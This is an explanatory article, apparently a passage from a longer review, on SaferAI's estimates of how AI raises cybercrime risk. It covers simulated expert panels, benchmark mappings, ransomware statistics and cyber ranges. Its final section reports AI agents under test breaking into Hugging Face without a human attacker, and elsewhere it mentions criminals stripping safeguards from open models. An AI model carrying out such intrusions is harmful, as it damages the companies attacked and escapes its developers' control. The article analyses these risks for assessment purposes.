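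Each simulated expert receives the baseline for a factor and a description of the hardest benchmark task that the imagined AI system can solve. The prompt then asks it to:

1. break the benchmark task into the actions needed to solve it, and judge how difficult they are;
2. reason about what a system at that level could do for the attacker;
3. make a first estimate of the factor;
4. give a range and consider what its limits would imply;
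5. give a final estimate.

The fourth step can expose a careless answer. For example, an upper limit of 99% for getting into the network would imply that almost no company of this size can keep the group out.

The team used only one round because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early tests. Discussion usually helps human experts, probably because each knows something the others don't. But five instances of the same model have the same knowledge, so discussion gives them little new information.

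A human cybersecurity expert then checked all the simulated uplift values for implausible ones. This should catch absurd answers, but a reviewer could easily miss estimates that are all somewhat too low.

### Comparison with the human experts

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

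The close agreement on probabilities is limited evidence that language models can substitute for experts, because both groups started from the same baselines and the 100% ceiling left them little room to disagree. For encrypting files, the baseline is 80%, so an answer of 90% would be within ten percentage points of any estimate that assumes AI helps. Quantities are a harder test because they have no such ceiling, and the simulated experts did not pass it.

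The large gap in total risk comes from multiplying the factors. If the simulated experts' estimates of both the number of groups and the attempts per group were 70% lower than the humans', their estimates would imply only 9% as many attacks (0.3 × 0.3). A few humans with very high estimates may also have widened the gap by raising the human average. Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may systematically underestimate the total risk. This would be true if the human estimates were right, but nobody has been able to check them.

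The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did. The personas were probably too similar, though the agreement could be genuine. Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model gave first-round answers to the ransomware questions that differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of their panel's answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. The five personas are therefore much closer to one opinion than to five, so a narrow spread among their answers is no reason for confidence.

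The simulated experts' uncertainty did not grow with the capability of the imagined systems either. The human experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes as the systems became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use.

Some simulated estimates even fell as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is a mistake, because the prompt says the system can solve all the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have been responding to how relevant each task was to the attack, as one expert in the malware pilot did, and that its judgment of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking. The ranking may well be wrong, but that wouldn't justify a fall, because each level only adds to the tasks the system can solve.

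### Different models, different answers

According to Murray and colleagues, the low estimates match SaferAI's earlier experiments, in which simulated experts tended to agree with the more conservative humans. But giving low estimates doesn't seem to be a general trait of language models. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5.0 percentage points from those of group A, the human group that expected a large uplift. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were even higher than group A's.

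The two models differed much more on quantities. The table shows the median final estimates in the ransomware scenario for a system at the hardest benchmark level. The last row is the product of the two rows above it, which gives only a rough idea of what each panel expected.

| | Baseline | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
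| *Attempts per year* | *2,000* | *12,000* | *8,370* | *157,500* |

GPT-5.1 estimated that AI would multiply the number of attempts by about four, while Opus 4.1 estimated about 79. An analyst who used only one of these models would not see how much the estimates differ.

The models' reasons do little to explain why their estimates of the number of groups differ. Both mentioned the same obstacles about equally often, such as law enforcement and the limited number of affiliates that ransomware operations can take on. GPT-5.1 described the imagined system as a skilled assistant for writing exploits, whereas Opus 4.1 predicted that it would let many more people do the technical work. Neither view implies a particular number of groups.

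#### A misread question

In another case, the models' reasoning did show what had gone wrong. According to the worksheet for the ransom question, 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. Multiplying them counts the payment rate twice, because the risk model already includes it as a separate factor.

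Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' step-by-step reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, which in a study with human experts would have required calling everyone back. This time every simulated expert began close to $550,000.

The second round made the error worse. One persona run on Opus 4.1 had originally read the question correctly and answered $575,000 for the easiest level. It cut its estimate to $275,000 after being shown the others' much lower estimates.

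The wrong starting point is exactly 70% below the right one, and 70% is also the largest gap the SaferAI team found between simulated and human estimates. The same misreading may have caused that gap, although the team used a different model and prompt. If so, part of the simulated experts' apparent caution came from an ambiguous worksheet.

### Questions with known answers

*Scalable Delphi* cites earlier studies which found that language models forecast future events almost as accurately as human crowds. But the risk model's inputs are rates under assumed conditions, which can't be determined from a single event. If one attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be 10% or 90%. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't show that a language model can estimate such rates.

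Lorenz and Fritz tested the models on a related question with a known answer. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the scores and descriptions of the other systems. They did this for Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 software flaws. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other systems' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

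Memory doesn't seem to explain this success, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when the researchers asked for the Cybench scores without showing any others. The models were worse at judging their own uncertainty than at predicting scores. Their ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The test shows that language models know a good deal about what AI systems can do. A risk estimate also requires knowledge of what criminals would do with those systems, which the test does not measure. Human experts could also predict benchmark scores well without having that knowledge.

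Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three repeated studies, the models' estimates were closer to the human experts' near known values, and differed more from the experts' and from each other further from those values. This is a serious weakness for a risk model meant to cover AI systems that do not exist yet.

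### Does the benchmark affect the answer?

Because simulated experts are cheap, analysts can ask them about the same factor twice, once with Cybench tasks and once with BountyBench tasks. If the two sets of answers are nearly the same, the agreement alone doesn't show why. The benchmarks may be interchangeable because both reflect a general capability that makes a system useful to attackers. Or the choice of task may barely affect the language model's answers, which would then be much the same for any difficult hacking problem that a system had solved.

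The phishing scenario gives some support to the second explanation. The simulated experts justified its large uplift by saying that existing AI models can write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. This argument is sensible, but neither benchmark tests these skills. The argument must have come from Claude's prior knowledge of AI models, and Claude could have produced it whichever hacking benchmark the prompt described.

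On the other hand, if a simulated expert ignored the tasks, we would not expect its estimate to fall when it was given a harder one. These falls suggest that a task's content sometimes affects the estimate, though not always in the right way.

The score-prediction test is only weak evidence on this point. Lorenz and Fritz found that naming the AI systems greatly improved the predictions, while describing the benchmark without naming the systems barely helped. But a benchmark description is little help to anyone who doesn't know which system they are judging.

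A better test would include a benchmark that is irrelevant to hacking. Analysts could tell the simulated experts that a system has solved the hardest problem in a set of chess puzzles, then ask how often criminals using it would break into a company. If they gave as high an estimate as they do for a hard BountyBench task, they would not be using the benchmark as evidence about hacking. Human experts should take the same test, since they may also raise their estimates for anything that sounds difficult.

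### Results for the nine scenarios

The table compares the cyber report's estimates for the AI systems of late 2025 with the baseline. "Current" capability here means Claude Sonnet 4.5's level on Cybench and o3's on BountyBench.

| Scenario | Attackers | Total risk | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraudulent business emails | OC1 | Higher (largest increase) | Higher |
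| Data theft with purchased passwords | OC2 | Higher | No improvement |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Higher | Higher |
| Overloading a company's services with traffic | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | OC3 | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
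| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Lower | No improvement |

The estimated risk rises in seven scenarios and falls in two. The estimates are higher still for systems that saturate both benchmarks. The simulated experts often predicted a jump once AI got past a particular obstacle. For the large infrastructure site, their reasoning was that current systems could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could.

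Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between the attackers' skill and the uplift. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts predicted that attackers who tried more often would run short of infrastructure or attract the police.

#### Why did the risk fall in two scenarios?

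Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. The first is the simulated experts' prediction that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This is possible, but attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help them. The simulated experts' responses also included the caveat that a top state-backed group could probably limit the problem.

The second reason is that the simulated experts often replaced the baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Many baseline ranges extend much further above the best guess than below it, which raises the mean, so replacing them in this way lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same or rises.

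For example, a best guess of ten groups with limits of one and 40 has a PERT mean of 13.5, as calculated earlier. A simulated expert who believes that AI will attract more groups might raise the best guess to 11 and give limits of eight and 13. (These figures are invented.) The new mean is

> (8 + 4 × 11 + 13) / 6 ≈ 10.8

The risk model would therefore record a 20% fall in the number of groups, although the simulated expert predicted an increase. If the same thing happened to three factors, the total risk would fall by almost half.

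These two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI makes spies or ransomware groups less effective. The narrower ranges also affect both OC2 scenarios and the one about overloading a company's services. Some factors there fell for the same reasons, but increases in others outweighed the falls, so the reported uplift is probably too low. Analysts could avoid the problem by asking how many times larger AI would make each factor, then multiplying the whole baseline distribution by the answer.

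Murray and colleagues warn against using the results directly for decisions without further validation, because simulated experts are still experimental. They think the results can still help with relative judgements, such as which risks to address first. These judgements also require caution, because a scenario may rank low only because its baseline ranges were very lopsided. The ranking may also depend on the model used, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running the ransomware questions cost Lorenz and Fritz between $11 and $76 per model, so analysts could afford to run all nine scenarios on several models and check whether the ranking stays the same.

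## Checking the estimates against events

Most of the evidence for SaferAI's estimates so far comes from comparing estimators with one another. Estimators can agree and still be wrong, so these comparisons provide little information about what attackers do. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the methodology paper and propose several ways of testing their models against real events.

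### Agreement between estimators

Before relying on simulated experts, the SaferAI team checked whether a language model could predict the first solve times of Cybench tasks from their descriptions. The team also checked whether the model's uplift estimates rose with task difficulty, responded sensibly to stronger attackers or better defences, and followed the same trends as human estimates. Murray and colleagues report good results on every check, with the model's estimates closely matching those of one of two groups of human experts. But only the solve-time check compares the model's predictions with measured outcomes, and those outcomes come from hacking competitions.

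Murray and colleagues also took AI systems with known scores on both benchmarks and asked for uplift estimates based on each benchmark separately. The two estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other, so they call the simulated experts internally consistent. But consistent estimates can still be far off. If AI really raised a success rate by 20 points, estimates of five and seven points would agree well and both be much too low.

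### The three falsified values

The reviewer objected to all three false baseline values that the team had planted, so Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned.

The evidence is weaker for one of the three false values. The team had raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and the reviewer wrote only that the estimates felt "a little high, too". Someone who believed the true figure was 85% could have written the same. The published log also leaves out his comments on the nine genuine values. If he also objected to most of those, his objections to the false ones would be little evidence that he could tell the two apart.

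The false values partly cancel out. Together they would lower the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 6.4% to about 3.9%, even though one of them cuts the probability of a step from 90% to 25%. A reviewer who saw only the total might not have noticed anything wrong, so there is good reason to review each step.

The check tests only the baseline, where the reviewer could draw on what he knew about real companies, for example that audit logs don't stop an intruder unless somebody reads them. Planting false values among the uplift estimates would reveal less, because he could compare them only with his own guesses.

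### Comparing the baseline with real payments

The baseline can be compared with at least one real total. In the small-company ransomware scenario, the ten groups together collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. They have about 100 members, and Murray and colleagues assume that about 3,000 people worldwide work as ransomware affiliates. If all 3,000 earned as much on average as these members, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the total for 2024 at $813 million.

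This suggests that the baseline is roughly the right size, but the number of affiliates is an assumption, and many combinations of factors would give the same total. For example, the groups would earn as much if they made twice as many attempts and succeeded half as often. The model also seems to fit individuals less well. One LockBit affiliate extorted $1.9 million over three years, or about $630,000 a year, three times the model's $210,000 per group member. But affiliates who end up in court may be more active than most.

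### Predictions registered before an experiment

To test the uplift estimates, Murray and colleagues would like to register predictions before researchers run uplift studies in cybersecurity. Each published prediction would state the effect that their model implies for a particular AI system. The researchers would then randomly assign people to attack a test network with or without that system and compare the results with the prediction. Both groups would face the same defences in the same period, so changes in the wider world could not explain a difference between them. Murray and colleagues expect this to be the least noisy test available.

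Such a study would still have to be large, because some of the predicted effects are small. The simulated experts' most likely value for gaining administrator rights is 76% with the AI systems of late 2025, against a baseline of 70%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 850 participants per group, assuming one attempt each, while the biology trial had 153 in total. The predicted effect on getting into the network is easier to test. For a system that saturates BountyBench, the most likely value is 76.5%, against a baseline of 60%, and about 120 participants per group would be enough.

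Some predictions can't be tested by experiment. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic study of a leading state's best hackers attacking espionage targets. A laboratory study also can't show how many people would attempt extortion or how often, and these are among the factors estimators disagree about most.

### The double-extortion prediction

For those factors, the evidence has to come from real attacks. Such evidence could test, for example, one of Murray and colleagues' ransomware models. The model implies that once AI saturates BountyBench, each group will carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks, in which it steals and encrypts the victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track attackers to notice.

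The size of the increase in attempted attacks depends on whose estimates the model uses. In the small-company scenario, the simulated experts' most likely number of attempts per group rises from 200 a year at baseline to about 250 at saturation. The human experts' median for the hardest level was 400. Successful attacks could increase more than attempts, because the success rate should rise too.

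Even a doubling would be hard to see in the public data. Murray and colleagues collected several figures on successful attacks per affiliate:

- LockBit had about 190 affiliates and attacked more than 2,500 victims over four years, or about three per affiliate each year.
- RansomHub made 88 attacks in February 2025. If it also had 190 affiliates, that is a rate of about six a year.
- Two convicted LockBit affiliates had carried out at least four and six attacks a year.
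- A much smaller LockBit made about 110 attacks in the first four months of 2025 with 75 affiliates, or four to five a year for each.

These figures differ by a factor of two. The RansomHub rate could also easily be wrong, because its number of affiliates comes from another operation.

Data on attempts are much worse. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 per affiliate by Murray and colleagues' calculation. That total probably includes every phishing email or automated scan. Murray and colleagues define an attempt as starting when a group tries to exploit a flaw it has discovered, and they found no figures that use this definition. They estimated 150 attempts a year from the working time of a ten-person group and 350 from past successes, then settled on 200.

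Estimates of how common double extortion is also depend on how it is defined. One source reports a second method of extortion in 41% of attacks, while others find stolen data in 83% to 96% of cases. The higher figures include attackers who steal data without encrypting anything. Some groups are moving to theft without encryption, including Cl0p, which was once known for double extortion. If others follow, double-extortion attacks could become rarer even while AI makes the same groups more productive. Counting all extortion attacks per group, with or without encryption, would be better.

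The prediction also can't be tested until someone shows that AI has saturated BountyBench. When the team made its estimates in late 2025, the benchmark's leaderboard lacked results for newer models, so the team used the score of OpenAI's o3. The team thinks this probably led it to underestimate the uplift from the best systems of the time, and it may itself run newer models on the benchmark in future.

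### Why trends are hard to credit to AI

An increase in ransomware attacks after a new model comes out may have another cause, because the attackers and their targets' defences are changing at the same time as AI capability. The baseline sources for the ransomware scenario contain two trends that would have been easy to mistake for effects of AI.

Ransomware groups spent an average of 4.5 days inside a victim's network in 2022 and less than 24 hours in 2023, according to the security company Secureworks. Secureworks thinks attackers were hurrying because defenders had become better at detecting them, and that attackers had also switched to simpler operations. We would also expect attackers to work faster with AI help, and ChatGPT came out between the two measurements.

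The number of active ransomware groups rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. AI bringing in new criminals could explain the rise, but so could the displacement of affiliates after the police broke up LockBit, one of the largest operations. Murray and colleagues note that more affiliates now seem to work alone after such raids.

The size of losses is also hard to interpret. In one survey by the security company Sophos, average ransom payments had risen to 2.6 times the previous year's level, and in a later one they had halved. In the simulated experts' estimates, AI that saturates the benchmarks would raise a small company's recovery cost by about 17%, which would be undetectable among changes of that size.

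Murray and colleagues advise tracking the best open models separately from the best closed ones. Criminals can download an open model and remove its safeguards, whereas a closed model's developer can block their accounts. Suppose a closed model saturates BountyBench in January, an open one does so in September, and attacks rise in October. The open model may have caused the rise, or criminals may have needed nine months to learn to use the closed one.

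#### Could the data refute the model?

According to Murray and colleagues, if a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures showed no effect, that would be strong evidence against the model. This is one of their main arguments for using numbers, since nobody can refute a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

The estimates assume that every attacker uses AI fully and has bypassed its safeguards. If only one attacker in ten did so, a tenfold increase for that attacker would multiply the total by only 1.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). The analyst would need to know how many attackers use AI before concluding anything from a small increase in the total.

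The ranges are also so wide that few outcomes would contradict them. In the small-company scenario, the simulated experts' 90% range for yearly harm is about $9 million to $1.7 billion with the AI systems of late 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with systems that saturate both benchmarks. A true figure of $300 million would fall within both ranges. Nobody publishes the true figure, because the scenario covers only one size of company, one kind of group and one way of getting in.

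Comparing steps of the attack might work better. The simulated experts expect that, at saturation, attackers will get much better at getting into the network but only slightly better at spreading to other machines. Murray and colleagues suggest that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which see many attacks, might notice changes at a single step. If attackers improved much more at spreading than at getting in, the mapping from benchmarks to steps would probably be wrong. Better defences at one step could also produce that pattern, but a police raid would be less likely to, since it should affect both steps.

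#### What single incidents can show

Reports of AI-assisted attacks rarely show how common such attacks are, because investigators find only some of them and victims often keep quiet. These reports can still be evidence against a claim that attackers would not find AI useful.

The simulated experts estimated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the harm from espionage, partly because the tools would mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues cite a November 2025 report in which Anthropic described disrupting the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Some spies evidently thought AI useful enough to build an operation around it, which is another reason to doubt the estimated reduction in harm, though one campaign doesn't show that espionage became more harmful overall.

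### When the benchmark runs out

If Claude Opus 4.6 can reliably solve all of Cybench, as its reported score suggests, the estimates for the top Cybench level now apply to an existing system. This should be a good opportunity to test them.

However, the simulated experts expected this to change very little. The table compares the baseline with their most likely values in the small-company scenario, as Murray and colleagues report them. It leaves out the ransom.

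| Risk factor | Benchmark | Baseline | AI of late 2025 | Benchmark saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Number of groups | BountyBench | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | BountyBench | 200 | 215 | 250 |
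| Spreading to other machines | Cybench | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the files | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | Cybench | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Moving from the late-2025 level to saturation on Cybench raises the product of spreading, encrypting and recovery cost by only about 12%. The same move on BountyBench roughly doubles the expected number of successful attacks. Multiplying most likely values only approximates the model's result. The increase from saturating Cybench is too small to check against ransomware statistics. Even the human experts who thought encryption almost certain to succeed would predict only about a quarter more successful attacks from that step, and existing sources disagree by more than that.

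Once Cybench is saturated, every later system gets the same top level on it, so the model gives the same estimates for spreading and encrypting however much better the system is. The experts also made their top-level estimates for a system that usually fails at anything harder. For a much more capable system, these estimates are better read as minimum values, assuming that greater capability doesn't make a system less useful to attackers.

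Switching to a harder benchmark would again give experts unsolved tasks to reason about, but they would have to redo their estimates for every factor tied to the old benchmark. In the human study of the small-company scenario, that means five of the ten factors.

### Simulated networks

A simulated network, or cyber range, is the most promising replacement. In April and May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported results from a range in which a complete attack takes 32 steps.

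A long chain of steps can separate systems that look nearly the same on short tasks. Suppose one system succeeds at each step 98% of the time and another 95%. Both would score close to the top on a benchmark of separate tasks. With one attempt at each step, the first would complete a 32-step chain about 52% of the time and the second about 19%.

A range could also fix the problem of systems that solve tasks out of order. If each step depends on the one before, a system that reaches step 20 must have completed the first 19. An expert could then picture an intruder who gets that far into a network, and that picture is much closer to the risk factors than a list of competition puzzles is.

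The institute cautions that the targets in its tests are undefended. An easily detected intruder could complete the range but be caught within minutes in a real network. How much this matters depends on the scenario. According to Murray and colleagues, small companies rarely watch for large transfers of data and may not respond to an alarm in time, so an undefended network is a fairly good model of some of the later steps of an attack. It is a worse model of the step where the attacker runs malicious code, since about half of companies have antivirus software, and worse still of an attack on a large company with its own security team.

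Evaluators could run the same attack on a cyber range with and without defenders. If a system succeeded in 60% of undefended runs and 10% of defended runs, experts would have direct evidence of how much its success depends on nobody responding. They would still need other evidence about the number of attackers and how much victims pay, because these tests don't measure either.

The SaferAI team is working on extending its risk models with cyber ranges, incident records, and transcripts of AI systems at work. This would make the models less dependent on two benchmarks.

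### Attacks without a human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human attacker. None of the nine scenarios covers this, because every actor in them is a person using AI as a tool.

Experts had warned the SaferAI team about AI agents as a new kind of actor. In the methodology paper, published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing scenarios favours attacks that were common in the past, but argue that new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. The Hugging Face breach came about seven months later. It shows that leaving such attacks out was a gap, though one breach doesn't show that they were wrong about the size of the risk.

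Adding a tenth scenario would not be simple, because its baseline would be zero. Without AI there are no AI agents to carry out an attack, so an expert can't estimate uplift as a multiple of the baseline number of attacks. Murray and colleagues describe the same difficulty for amateurs attacking a uranium plant, which presumably never happens now. In both cases, someone has to estimate the absolute number of attackers and attempts without a past rate.

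If many copies of one model take part in a break-in, it is unclear whether analysts should count them as one actor or as hundreds. The number of copies depends on how many a developer runs and how well it contains them, not on the incentives that draw people into crime. A hacking benchmark could help estimate whether such agents would succeed once they tried, but to estimate how often they would try, analysts would need evidence about how the agents behave when nobody has told them to attack.
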